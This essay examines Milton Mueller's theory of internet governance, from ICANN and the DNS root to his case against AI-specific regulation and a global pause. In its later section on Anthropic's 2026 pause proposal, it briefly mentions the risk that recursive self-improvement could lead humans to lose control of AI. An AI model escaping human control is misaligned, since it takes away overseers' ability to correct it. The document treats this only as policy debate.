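# How Milton Mueller's theory of internet governance shapes his view of AI governance

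## ICANN and the fight over the internet's address system

Milton Mueller, a scholar of communications policy, has argued for decades that non-state institutions govern global networks better than territorial states do. He now opposes regulatory regimes aimed at artificial intelligence (AI) as such. He is a professor in Georgia Tech's School of Public Policy and directs the Internet Governance Project, which combines policy analysis with advocacy. The earliest publications in his *Curriculum Vitae* are about telephone deregulation and radio spectrum, and the first on domain names dates from 1998.

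The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, took on the job of coordinating the internet's names and addresses in 1998. Mueller developed much of his thinking about internet governance, meaning the making and enforcing of shared rules for the internet, by watching ICANN and arguing with it. His first book on ICANN, *Ruling the Root* (2002), is close to an indictment, while his second, *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), defends it with reservations. He also took part in the disputes he describes, as an early campaigner for an elected ICANN board.

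### The DNS root

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical address, but people prefer names. The domain name system (DNS) translates between the two using a hierarchy of records. The DNS root is the list at the top of this hierarchy, and it gives the location of the records for every domain ending, such as .org or .ru. To find example.org, a computer first queries a root server, which returns the location of the machines that hold the records for .org. One of those machines then returns the location of the records for example.org, which contain the numerical address.

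The technology doesn't force the world to use a single list. In *Competing DNS Roots* (2001), Mueller pointed out that anyone can set up a rival root and persuade internet providers to direct their queries to it, and that several entrepreneurs had done so. They were held back by a network externality, the economist's term for the effect that makes a product more valuable to each user as other people adopt it. A name under a rival root works only for people whose provider consults that root. Few customers therefore want such a name, so few providers consult the rival root, and the name remains of little use. Mueller cites an estimate that only 0.3% of the world's name servers pointed to alternative roots in mid-2000.

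The harm a rival root does depends on what is in its list. If it copies the official list and adds a few endings, its customers can still reach everybody, though outsiders cannot reach names under the new endings. If two roots assign the same ending to different organizations, one name can lead to two different sites, which harms users of both roots. Mueller expected buyers and providers to avoid that outcome on their own, by converging on one root or coordinating the two lists. He therefore wanted the law to leave rival roots alone, as an alternative in case the managers of the main root abused their position.

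The same pull towards a single list gives power to whoever edits it. The editor decides who runs each domain ending and can attach conditions when granting that right. This makes the list a control point, a single resource whose holder can impose rules on everyone who depends on it. Mueller saw it as the only centralized control point in an otherwise distributed network.

### How a technical list became a regulator

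*Ruling the Root* is a work of institutional economics, which studies how rules and property rights arise and whom they favour. Its argument starts with the $50 a year that Network Solutions, the company that registered .com names, began to charge for them in the mid-1990s. Others saw that selling names under new endings could be a good business. But nobody had settled whether a name belonged to the first person to register it or to the company that held it as a trademark, or who could grant a firm the exclusive right to sell names under .web. Engineers, trademark owners, registries, governments and civil liberties groups fought over these questions for about six years, and ICANN emerged as the settlement.

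Registries need a place in the root to do much business, so ICANN could use its contracts to impose policies that had little to do with keeping names unique. Trademark owners gained most. A dispute policy let them take a name from its holder through private arbitration if they could show "bad faith", and "sunrise" periods gave them first pick of names whenever a new domain ending opened. Trademark law has limits that protect fair use and free speech, and Mueller thought a system of exclusive technical assignments would override them. Salon's *The end of the revolution* (2002), a review with long excerpts from the book, gives the example of Yahoo, which could stop even non-competitors from registering names that contained its own. WHOIS, a contact directory that network engineers had used to fix faults, became in Mueller's words "a surveillance tool for intellectual property holders."

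Mueller also argued that ICANN restricted entry to the market. In August 2000 it invited bids for new domain endings and charged each bidder a non-refundable $50,000. According to Mueller, 43 organizations applied for nearly 300 endings, and in November ICANN approved seven. He saw no technical obstacle to adding thousands and thought the limit was political. He argued that the incumbent registries and trademark interests in ICANN's governing coalition had little to gain from new endings, and that scarcity gave ICANN its power over the industry.

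Reviewers at the time read the book the same way. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate, compared the root as Mueller describes it to broadcast spectrum, because in both cases an authority makes a resource scarce and then uses the licences to pursue other policies (*Marc Rotenberg reviews Milton Mueller's new book on ICANN*, 2002). Maureen Sirhal, in the Washington Examiner's *Internet Rules* (2002), quoted Mueller's description of ICANN as "an institution that ties the need for technical coordination to regulation of the industry". She objected that he ignored the good ICANN had done, since customers could now choose among competing sellers of domain names. Retailers did compete, but that doesn't answer Mueller's complaint about the supply of domain endings.

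In this first version of Mueller's argument, the address system is controlled mostly by private interests working through a private body, ICANN. Mueller worried about concentrated control without accountability, whoever held it. Rotenberg, unlike Mueller, suggested that governance perhaps belongs with governments, which find it very hard to take away the right to vote once they have granted it.

### From the 1997 framework to independence

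For years a computer scientist named Jon Postel had maintained the internet's address lists with US Defense Department funding. Mueller dates the new model of governance to 1997, when the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. The framework rejected both national regulation of the internet and control by intergovernmental bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. It proposed private contracts that would apply worldwide. A 1998 government white paper then called on the "global Internet community" to form a nonprofit, and set a deadline of 30 September 2000 for the US government to give up control.

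In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, Mueller said Postel gathered ICANN's board "somewhat secretly, somewhat arbitrarily". The Commerce Department accepted ICANN on condition that it create a membership that would help elect the board. ICANN delayed, cut the number of elected seats, and held a worldwide vote in 2000. The winners included the critics Karl Auerbach and Andy Müller-Maguhn, a member of the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club. The rest of the board kept the critics out of decisions, and ICANN later abolished the elections.

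The lesson of that episode is still debatable. In the subtitle of his 2004 law review article, *The End of the Experiment*, John Palfrey wrote that ICANN's foray into global internet democracy "failed". Mueller told Lovink, in *ICANN, WSIS and the Making of a Global Civil Society*, that the vote had succeeded and that ICANN ended it because "the ruling party lost the election." More people had registered than ICANN could handle, which he took as a sign of vitality. He conceded that about 35 people chose the African member, and that voters in Europe and Asia had rallied behind candidates from their own countries. Even on his account, the episode supports Rotenberg's warning, because a private corporation granted a vote and then withdrew it, and nothing in its structure prevented that.

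Distrust of ICANN gave the US government its reason to stay involved. In 2002 ICANN's own president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. Other governments resented the US government's special position. At the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process of the early 2000s, they claimed authority over public policy for the internet and attacked American control of the root of the address system, but the summit did not resolve the issue.

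Mueller gives two reasons why the US government finally agreed to give up its oversight of ICANN. At an ITU conference in late 2012, US officials opposed any larger role for states in running the internet, and other governments answered that the United States already had such a role. He told Hendrix that this contradiction led the administration to do what it had promised in 1998. Then, in June 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance. Mueller acknowledges that control of ICANN had no part in the surveillance programme, but the two became a single grievance in world politics. Early in 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its oversight if ICANN first reformed itself. This began the IANA transition, named after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, the function of keeping the central lists.

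The reform took two years and required a complete overhaul of ICANN's bylaws. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz and his allies accused President Obama of handing the internet to Russia and China. Mueller describes this dispute as a contest between nationalists and globalists, which leaves out a group in between. TechFreedom, a Washington think tank, supported ending US oversight in principle, but its 2016 white paper, announced as *Extension & Partial Transition Needed to Address Remaining Questions*, listed twelve sets of concerns about the plan. The US government's role ended in October 2016, sixteen years later than first planned.

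### Ukraine's request of 2022

Ukraine severely tested the arrangement four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began. On 28 February 2022 its deputy prime minister, Fedorov (2022), wrote to ICANN's chief executive asking ICANN to revoke the Russian domain endings .ru, .рф and .su, help revoke the security certificates of sites under them, and shut down root servers on Russian soil. He argued that Russian propaganda sites had made the invasion possible and that these measures would steer users towards reliable information. Ukraine separately asked RIPE NCC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in Europe, to withdraw the addresses of its Russian members.

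Natalie Campbell and Carl Gahnberg of the Internet Society, a nonprofit with roots in the engineering community, analyzed the consequences in their *Internet Impact Brief* (2022). If .ru had been removed from the root, look-ups of names ending in .ru would gradually have stopped working everywhere. The machines behind those names would have stayed online, and a service that also had a .com name would still have been reachable through it. Campbell and Gahnberg expected workarounds that would fragment the name space. An obvious one would have been a Russian copy of the root with .ru restored, since any network operator can easily run a local copy. The rest of the request would have achieved less or was outside ICANN's power. Closing the Russian root servers would only have slowed some queries, and independent operators run those servers. Separate certificate authorities control the certificates.

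ICANN refused within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that its policies did not let it disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative, and that its mission did not extend to sanctions, "regardless of the provocations". Mueller had opposed the request in CircleID's *ICANN, Ukraine and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (2022), while supporting economic sanctions on Russia. He wrote that compliance would be institutional suicide, because if two officials could act alone, as the letter implied, ICANN's procedure for making policy was dead. He also thought a global cut-off would be disproportionate, since Ukrainian networks could block Russian addresses themselves, and would harm Russians who needed outside news. He did not rule out transferring .ru to a new operator some day if ICANN's members first agreed on a general policy for such cases.

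Mueller now cites the refusal as evidence of ICANN's neutrality, and it is good but limited evidence. The DNS Research Federation, a British nonprofit, also thinks ICANN made the right decision, but it warned two years later, in *Reflecting on the Internet community's response to the Ukraine invasion*, that one board of directors still has the authority to split the root. Ukraine also had no legal power over ICANN, a Californian corporation. An order from the US government would be a harder test, and ICANN has not faced one over .ru. A neutral root also did not keep Russia fully connected. Days after the refusal, two of the largest American internet carriers ended their service there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Revisit of the Domain Name System After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*.

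### Mueller's lessons and the complainants' record

The first lesson Mueller draws in *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* is that new institutions are hard to build. In a 2024 keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), he said ICANN's period of turmoil lasted thirteen years. In its summary of the book, the Internet Governance Project (2025) says ICANN's problems of organization and accountability lasted fifteen years. This happened even though conditions were favourable. Domain names were a new resource over which only one national government had authority, so ICANN did not have to take power from an established regulator, but it still set off a long struggle with states.

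A second lesson concerns participation, which Mueller distinguishes sharply from accountability. For years ICANN offered working groups, comment periods and review committees instead of a way to remove its leaders. Mueller told Hendrix that participating takes time and money, so specialists and firms with a commercial interest do most of it. This is one reason he distrusts the word "multistakeholder", the usual label for rule-making in which business, civil society, technical experts and governments all take part.

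In Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, Mueller writes that the story has "a moderately happy ending" overall, because registries under non-state control have largely stayed out of geopolitical fights. He thinks the experience also holds lessons for AI. He lists faults that remained after the transition: slow policymaking, a late response to Europe's data protection law, the attempted sale of the .org registry, and ICANN's continuing exposure to US jurisdiction.

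The main recourse for people with complaints against ICANN is the Independent Review Process, in which an outside panel decides whether ICANN has broken its own bylaws. In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, published on CircleID in early 2026, Sophia Bekele argues that complainants can win there and still gain nothing. She is an interested party, because her company, DotConnectAfrica, applied for .africa and won a ruling that the board had violated its bylaws, but never got a trial of its evidence of staff misconduct. Her other examples do not depend on her own grievance. In the .registry case, the claimant won and the panel ordered ICANN to pay $235,000 in fees, but the applications at stake, for .inc, .llc and .llp, remained denied. The .persiangulf case ran for eleven years and cost more than $274,000 in panel fees. It ended in January 2026, when it emerged that the claimant company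 had ceased to exist in 2018.

Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. A panel that reviews procedure can find a breach without deciding that the complainant deserved the domain, so winning a review but not getting the domain doesn't by itself prove that the process is a sham. The .persiangulf case is more damaging because nobody involved noticed for about eight years that there was no claimant, all of them after the 2016 reforms that Mueller praises. Charles Mok, the Stanford scholar whom Bekele was answering, accepted in his reply that her examples were "no doubt true", but added that ICANN had at least included civil society from the beginning.

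Analysts who were not litigating have also criticised ICANN. A paper from Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds a gap between ICANN's theory and its practice: every voice counts equally, however self-interested, and the means of breaking a deadlock or asserting the public interest are weak. The paper adds that European officials are troubled that sovereign states rank below the directors of a private corporation, although they consider this more of a problem in concept than in practice. Mueller regards that demotion of states as the ICANN regime's main achievement. He grants that the regime has "ugly and inefficient aspects", but said in the 2024 keynote that all the known alternatives seem worse.

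## Mueller's case for governance without states

Mueller's preference for ICANN over its alternatives comes from a general theory, which he set out in *Networks and States* (2010). He follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. That monopoly gives a state firm control over whatever stays inside its borders, such as a national telephone company. The internet crosses borders by default, and Mueller thinks states cannot govern it the same way without damaging it.

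Spinuzzi's (2011) review, *Reading :: Networks and States*, lists five ways Mueller says the internet strains the authority of states. It makes communication global and vastly increases its scale. It spreads control over many separate operators, so control no longer matches political units. It has produced its own governing institutions, including ICANN. It also changes who takes part in politics by making it easier for people to organize.

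Mueller describes two kinds of network that can supply rules without states. An associative cluster has no membership list and nobody in charge, and its rules are a by-product of each participant's decisions about whom to deal with. For instance, if enough mail operators refuse messages from a known spammer, they have in effect made a rule against spam. A network organization is deliberately created and has criteria for who can be a member. Conflict over who benefits can turn a cluster into a network organization and eventually into a hierarchy, which is roughly what happened when the dispute over domain names produced ICANN.

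Security is a hard case for this theory because states have traditionally provided it. Mueller, Schmidt and Kuerbis studied how operators secure the routing of internet traffic and how they responded to Conficker, a large network of hijacked computers. They concluded that voluntary negotiation, with no authority above the parties, is prevalent on the internet. *Who should govern the Internet?*, a 2012 review in Issues in Science and Technology, criticized Mueller's book for making security look too easy, as if the lessons of fighting spam covered all of it, and for paying only lip service to the protection of children. The criticism is fair, because network operators can stop spammers, who need their networks, by refusing to deal with them, but they can't imprison anyone.

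### Denationalized liberalism

Mueller calls the political position he builds on this theory "denationalized liberalism". It is liberal in the classical sense, valuing individual freedom and free trade. "Denationalized" means that people hold these freedoms as members of a worldwide community, whatever state they live in. Technology Liberation Front's *Mueller’s Networks and States = Classical Liberalism for the Information Age* (2010) quotes his main commitments at length: everyone has a right to send and receive information regardless of frontiers, governance across borders should come from voluntary networks unless there is a good case for hierarchy, and internet users and suppliers should form an autonomous global polity. Mueller admitted that such an ideology "needs to answer tough questions" about when hierarchical power is justified.

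Mueller places this position on a map with two axes, which Spinuzzi's review confirms. One axis is the scale of governance and the other is its form.

| | Networked | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| **Transnational** | Denationalized liberalism | Global governmentality |
| **National** | Networked nationalism | Cyber-reactionaries |

Mueller drew the map because he found left and right a poor guide to these questions. A socialist and a conservative who both want their own government to command the internet belong in the same box. The map also shows that his objection to national regulators is separate from his objection to a world regulator. He rejects global rules that a single state imposes, too, and derided American authority over ICANN as "unilateral globalism".

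Johannes Thumfart, who defends digital sovereignty, accused Mueller of presenting liberalism as a technological necessity. Mueller replied in the Internet Governance Project's *The Debate on Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) that liberalism is a normative position, and that he would have no reason to argue for it if it were inevitable. Someone who shares none of Mueller's values can therefore accept that the internet strains territorial authority. To conclude that states should give way, that person would also have to value free communication and trade more than what states want to protect.

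### Fitting the network to national borders

After the Snowden disclosures, some governments called for data to stay on their own territory, and defenders of the open internet warned that it would fragment. In *Will the Internet Fragment?* (2017), Mueller argued that fragmentation was the wrong name for the problem. His later speech *Hague Keynote Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020) explains that the internet would fragment only if it split between incompatible versions of the Internet Protocol, the common language that lets separate networks exchange data. There was no sign of that. Instead, he saw states trying to make authority over the network match their legal borders, which he called "alignment".

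Mueller thinks states will always try to align the internet with their borders and will never fully succeed. By sovereignty he means supreme and exclusive authority. A state could get it by cutting its outside connections and ruling only the network inside its borders, but no major economy can afford to. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, took this course when he cut off his country's access. A state could also defeat every other claimant and rule the whole network, but only one state could do that. States want both sovereignty and a connected internet, and Mueller's "jurisdictional paradox" is that they can't have both.

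Krishnamurthy (2025) writes in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* that the consensus among lawyers for a quarter of a century has been that territorial sovereignty applies online as it does offline, because the equipment and the users are all on some state's territory. Krishnamurthy doubts that this settles the matter, partly because international law has no safeguards to stop states from splintering the internet. Mueller accepts that the equipment is on state territory but calls the legal doctrine useless for solving current problems. He compares cyberspace to the high seas, a commons that no state owns. Cyberspace's protocols are open to anyone, and the space they create when machines interact does not correspond to any territory.

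Europe's data protection law is a good test of the paradox. It binds companies wherever they are based, and most multinational American firms complied to keep their European business. Other countries copied the law, and ICANN had to change how it handles registration data. Mueller takes this as evidence for his view because the result was a global rule rather than one confined by borders. But the European Union got much of what it wanted without cutting itself off from the network or ruling it. The paradox holds for complete control but applies much less to partial control, which Mueller grants states have over internet providers and social media platforms.

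### Two objections to state control

Mueller also has two objections to the way states behave. The first is that they cannot run anything global together because they are, as he told Hendrix, "too militaristic and nationalistic to cooperate with each other". His main evidence is the conflict between the United States and China. The US government shut the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE out of its market, tried to ban the apps WeChat and TikTok, and restricted exports of chip technology. China responded by developing its own chips and mobile operating system. In the 2020 speech, Mueller compared the chip controls to the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941.

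Mueller's other objection is that states do much of the harm that people ask them to prevent. In his 2024 keynote in The Hague, which the Internet Governance Project published, he named state actors as one of the most prominent sources of "censorship, cybercrime, disinformation, sabotage and espionage". Hong Kong's national security law, for example, covers offences that non-residents commit abroad. Mueller said that after it passed, WhatsApp discussion groups he knew of Hong Kong emigrants suddenly fell silent. He extends the charge to the United States. In 2012 the US State Department objected that a code of conduct drafted by a group led by China and Russia treated foreign messages as a security threat. Mueller points out that American strategy documents of 2017 and 2018 describe foreign propaganda in much the same way.

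The two objections can conflict. Hostility between states is a reason to expect little from treaties, but it isn't a reason to oppose regulation by a government at home, and the objection would be weaker if relations improved. The harm that states do would remain a problem however well they cooperated, and cooperation could make it worse. Governments did negotiate a UN treaty on cybercrime, which Mueller cites as a danger to human rights. The treaty strengthens his claim that state power is dangerous, but it weakens his claim that states can't agree.

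In the 2024 keynote, Mueller said that states should still use hierarchical power to prosecute violent criminals, track down ransomware gangs, and deter commercial fraud and abuses of private data. He expects looser arrangements for most other problems, such as policing online content. Fact-checkers and groups that report images of child abuse appoint themselves, as volunteers who fought spam did in the 1990s. Platforms choose which of them to listen to, and users and advertisers can leave a platform whose choices they dislike. Mueller conceded that these groups make mistakes and that it is unclear how to hold them to account.

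### Why Mueller rejects the word "multistakeholder"

The 2012 review in Issues in Science and Technology describes Mueller as a champion of "multistakeholderism". The description has some basis, since as late as 2020 he called for institutions that are "global, multistakeholder and supersede the sovereign state". But he had long had doubts about the idea. *Milton Mueller, Will the Internet Fragment?* (Budnitsky, 2017) reports that he listed faith in multistakeholderism among three inadequate responses to alignment, alongside closer legal cooperation between states and giving up.

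In his 2024 keynote, Mueller dropped the word altogether. He said nobody used it when the internet's technical community set up its standards body and address registries, or when ICANN was founded. It came from UN summits of the 1990s, and the internet community adopted it between 2002 and 2005 to win over governments at the World Summit on the Information Society. The drawback was the summit's 2005 Tunis Agenda, which gave each group a separate role and reserved public policy for states. Calling everybody a stakeholder hid the difference between this arrangement and ICANN's, where private actors were already making public policy and governments only gave advice.

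Mueller complains that any organization can invite many participants, call itself multistakeholder and still keep the decision for itself. "The real question is: who decides?" he said. *Use and Abuse of MSism* had already distinguished people who use the term to mean participation on an equal footing from those who use it to mean that one party consults the others and then decides alone. Mueller prefers "governance by non-state actors" because it specifies who holds the power. In the Internet Governance Project's *The Debate Over Multistakeholderism* (2024), he explained that he was attacking the label to save the institutions.

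The UN's twenty-year review of the summit, in December 2025, shows why the distinction matters. The General Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum, a discussion body with no power to make policy, a permanent part of the UN. The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* calls the outcome "a significant victory". Mueller's project, which had wanted the UN process to end and the forum to become independent, titled its account *WSIS+20 The UN Swallows the IGF* (2025). The evidence favours Mueller on who decides. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, described non-state actors' role in the review as influential but "non-decisional". His project did approve, with reservations, of a new track for governments inside the forum, because governments would have to discuss their positions there with everyone else.

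### The critics' case and Mueller's replies

Alexander Klimburg, a fellow at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argues that Mueller leaves states out of his account of a system they built. In *The Internet's Two Bodies* (CircleID, 2024), he points out that the early institutions had their "autonomy" while the US government had influence over ICANN. His second reply, *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents* (CircleID, 2024), examines the 1997 framework that Mueller treats as the blueprint. Klimburg finds that the framework has only one sentence on the mission that became ICANN and doesn't mention an internet community. It also assumes that the US government will seek international agreements in nine areas.

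Klimburg adds that liberal governments protected the system from its enemies. Between 2008 and 2013, he writes, the UN's telecommunications agency and several states invested heavily in an organization in Malaysia, hoping it would take over functions from ICANN. The US government's decision to give up its oversight of ICANN helped stop them. He therefore thinks staying away from talks between governments is dangerous, and cites the Red Cross, which attends every meeting that could affect humanitarian law, even when it disagrees with the whole discussion.

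Richard Hill, a former official of the same UN agency, points out in *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation* that ICANN governs through private contracts, but national law applies to those contracts and national authorities enforce them. He also asks how an internet community would take sovereignty from states, since most such changes in history involved violence.

Mueller answers the historical argument by saying that the US government's contribution was to give authority away. It bypassed other governments and kept them off ICANN's board. He had earlier called the dominance of states a historically contingent fact, in Cato Unbound's *Best of the Blogs* (2007). That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks states must always rule, but it doesn't remove the dependence that Klimburg and Hill describe, because a non-state body that exists by a state's permission needs that state to keep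 tolerating it. In 2017, Mueller proposed that engineers, digital rights groups, internet businesses and sympathetic states form a political movement for a "transnational popular sovereignty".

Budnitsky objects that this movement would admit Facebook and exclude anti-capitalists, and that Mueller examines companies far less critically than he does governments. Others doubt that ordinary people would have much say. Hill notes that about half of humanity was offline in 2017, and that many of those online lack the English, the technical knowledge or the time to take part. Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN board member, commented under Klimburg's second article that stakeholderism is "merely a nice word for oligarchy". He wrote that a person who owns a business and some intellectual property gets several seats, while most people get none.

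Mueller's remarks to Hendrix on the cost of participating show that he agrees with much of this. He told Klimburg that participation means little unless participants can make decisions or hold the decision-makers accountable. His example of accountability is ICANN's independent review, but its record only weakly supports his argument. A body that is accountable to its own community is also not necessarily accountable to people who could never afford to join it.

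He also acknowledges that his theory leaves questions open. In the 2024 keynote he said that the existing internet institutions cannot take on problems such as content moderation or digital currencies, so new ones would have to be built, which is slow work. A year later he told Hendrix that a better balance between markets and regulation would not come from the nation-state and seemed unlikely to come from an agreement among states. He added that private institutions do not seem able to impose hard regulation either. "I don't know where that's going," he said.

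## From internet theory to opposing AI-specific regulation

Mueller is unsure where new rules for the digital economy should come from, but he firmly opposes an AI-specific regime, meaning one that regulates AI as a category through measures such as model licensing, a global pause or an international AI agency. He and the Internet Governance Project have argued against such a regime in articles, speeches and official comments since 2024. Their argument has five steps, only some of which come from his work on the internet.

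| Step | Claim | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is a set of applications of the digital ecosystem, so rules for "AI" reach all computing. | New |
| 2 | AI has no equivalent of the DNS root to give rivals a shared interest in one institution. | Inherited from his study of ICANN |
| 3 | Rival states would defect from a pause or treaty. | Inherited from his view of states |
| 4 | Enforcing a pause or treaty would require worldwide surveillance of computing. | Mixed: the fear of state surveillance is inherited, but the scale of it depends on step 1 |
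| 5 | Liability, sector rules, contracts and markets should deal with harms use by use. | Mixed: the trust in contracts and markets is inherited, but the reliance on national regulators is new |

Mueller also argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds the full range of human cognitive abilities, is a myth. This is a separate premise, but parts of his case against AI-specific regulation depend on it.

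### AI as distributed computing

Mueller thinks "AI" is the wrong name for what people want to govern. He sees instead a "digital ecosystem", the global system of computing devices, networks, data and software, and a great variety of applications that run on it. A spam filter, a translation service and a self-driving car all use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, but they do different jobs and can cause different kinds of harm. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) rejected the label altogether. He granted that denying AI's existence might seem "tendentious and exaggerated", but thought it cleared the way for a better description.

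Mueller's evidence is mostly historical. He argues that computer scientists knew from the 1940s that computing could lead to intelligent automation, and that every problem now blamed on AI came up earlier, as the internet and other forms of computing developed. *It's Just Distributed Computing*, his 2025 article on the thesis, uses three short case studies to show that large machine learning applications have existed since the rise of the internet and provoked the same concerns. Mueller then works out which parts of the ecosystem five recent proposals for governing AI would have to control. He concludes that governing AI's capabilities requires control of data, computing power, networks and software, or "total control of distributed computing".

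Mueller's example of the Chinese model DeepSeek helps explain why control would have to spread so far. He told Hendrix that DeepSeek is already present and spreading in countries where people may say they don't want it, because its makers released it openly and anybody can copy it. To stop the copying, a government would have to police networks and computers at home as well as developers abroad.

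The argument is persuasive against attempts to keep a capability out of everyone's hands, but less so against narrower rules. Aircraft depend on steel, fuel and radio, but aviation law doesn't regulate all steel, and an AI law could likewise apply only to the few companies that train the largest models. In October 2025 Mueller wrote for the Internet Governance Project that the investment boom confirmed his thesis, since the money was going to data centres, chips, cloud connections and power supplies as well as to software developers. This spending confirms that AI depends on the rest of the ecosystem, but it doesn't show whether AI causes new problems.

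### Why ICANN is not a model for AI

In his 2024 keynote, published by the Internet Governance Project, Mueller said he laughs when the UN, the OECD or a group of public-spirited businesses and scientists calls for global governance of AI. He asked, "What is their point of leverage for governance?" and said that AI has "no centralized root zone" and no Nash equilibrium that would bring the parties together.

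The DNS is in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. The network externality that holds back rival roots keeps it there, because an operator gains little by switching to a conflicting root, even if it dislikes the people who run the main one. Hostile governments can therefore still want .com to lead to the same place, and this shared interest gave ICANN both a task and leverage over the companies it contracts with.

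Nothing similar holds AI developers together. A Chinese company's model works just as well if American companies follow different safety rules, or none. Some researchers think control over chips could provide the missing leverage, an idea called compute governance. Lennart Heim presented it at a meeting described in the Internet Governance Project's *AI Governance Workshop Summary* (2024).

The second obstacle Mueller sees is that AI, unlike domain names, is used in fields where many states already have authority or want it, above all national security. He thinks the interests involved diverge too much for "a common institutional home", let alone common rules.

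This is a good reason to think that nobody can copy ICANN for AI. But it does not rule out every kind of agreement, because governments sometimes sign treaties in areas that have nothing like the DNS root, as they did on cybercrime. To show that an AI treaty would fail, Mueller also needs a claim about how states would behave after signing it.

### The case against a pause

Mueller argued in the 2025 article that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. He doubted that rivals such as the United States, China, Russia and India trusted each other enough to halt their work, or would open their advanced software and hardware to foreign inspectors. Leading in AI is thought to bring military and commercial advantages, so each country would have a strong incentive to cheat. Even if inspectors caught a powerful state cheating, the others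 could not make it stop.

Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Take two rival states that can each either pause or build, and suppose that each ranks the four outcomes in this order, from best to worst:

1. It builds while its rival pauses.
2. Both pause.
3. Both build.
4. It pauses while its rival builds.

A state does better by building whether its rival pauses or builds, so both build, although both would have preferred a mutual pause. The DNS root creates the opposite incentive, because an operator that leaves on its own mostly hurts itself.

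The Internet Governance Project's *So Much for Global Governance of AI* (2025) treated the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 as a case of defection. Vice President JD Vance announced there that the United States led in AI and meant to keep its lead. The Project added that, even before Donald Trump's election, governments had begun to shift from treating AI as a threat to humanity to treating it as a strategic technology they must race to control. The summit shows how weak the commitment to joint rules was, but it is weaker evidence about how a binding pause would fare, because the United States had no such agreement to break. Mueller doesn't welcome the race either. He wrote in October 2025 that those who want AI regulated for safety and those who want their country to win both push towards centralization.

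#### The reply to Anthropic

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt development of the most advanced AI. It was concerned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might increase the risk of humans losing control. The Internet Governance Project replied the same month by quoting Mueller's 2025 argument about defection.

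Anthropic had recognized that competition makes a pause difficult, and it promised research on the systems that a credible one would need. The Project answered that ways to verify compliance might help, but that the hard part is getting rival states to commit, not knowing what to do. It had learned this from its earlier effort to promote a neutral international organization that would establish who was behind cyberattacks. It thought rival states were unlikely to join any institution that made them share data and perhaps give up a competitive advantage.

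That experience is relevant, but it doesn't make the research pointless. Mueller's own list of obstacles includes a lack of trust, and states that could check on each other would need less trust. Anthropic was also asking only for the option of a pause. The Project opened with a weaker argument, that humans were still around three years after an open letter had called for a pause and that unemployment was only 4.3%. Neither fact is much of a guide to what more capable systems will do.

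Mueller also objects that a pause would be dangerous if it worked, because it would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". This follows from his view that AI is just computing. If any computer might be running forbidden software, inspectors have to watch them all. They would have far less to watch if dangerous systems could be built only in a few very large data centres, so the amount of surveillance depends on a technical question that can't be answered with his internet theory.

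The Project's reply also cited an earlier misuse of security powers. In the 1970s the US government classified encryption as a weapon, and for decades it tried to keep strong encryption away from civilians so it could keep spying. The Project saw a similar risk in a Trump administration order, issued two days before Anthropic's post, that lets developers give federal agencies early access to their most capable models. It feared that Anthropic's warnings would encourage officials to see AI as a weapon in the competition with China. The encryption case is a good reason to worry about review by one country's security agencies, but it is less relevant to an international pause, in which governments would have to restrain themselves as well as their citizens.

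### Regulating uses instead of AI

Mueller's alternative is to regulate specific applications. The fullest account is in the Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), which comments on a government subcommittee's proposals. The Project argues that how strictly the state intervenes should depend only on how much damage a particular product or service could do, regardless of whether anyone calls it "AI".

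This scheme relies heavily on contracts. Developers already sign licences to acquire training data, and the Project expected buyers of machine learning products to negotiate with sellers over who is liable when something goes wrong. Riskier uses would come under the rules of their own sector. The Project suggested that software for medical diagnosis might go through the same kind of review as prescription drugs, and that software for aircraft navigation should meet the standards for other aviation technology. Existing law would cover many remaining harms. Gender discrimination is already illegal in India, for example, so a person would not need a new AI law to challenge a program that discriminates.

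These tools would work together if, for example, an electric utility bought machine learning software to forecast demand and switch power lines. Its contract with the seller would determine who pays if a bad forecast damages equipment. Because a failure could black out a city, the electricity regulator would test the software before use, as it would other critical equipment, and might require that engineers be able to override it. Residents who lost power could seek compensation under ordinary liability law. If the utility also used a chatbot to answer questions about bills, consumer protection law would probably be enough. Neither use would require a licence for the underlying model.

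Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, gave a reason for this approach at the Project's 2024 workshop. He argued that safety cannot be found "in" a model, because its dangers depend on how people use it and whom it affects. But a single model can serve a power grid, a hospital and a bank, and a flaw in it would then be a problem for three regulators at once. The Project partly addressed this problem in its comments to India by supporting, in principle, a committee to coordinate the work of different ministries.

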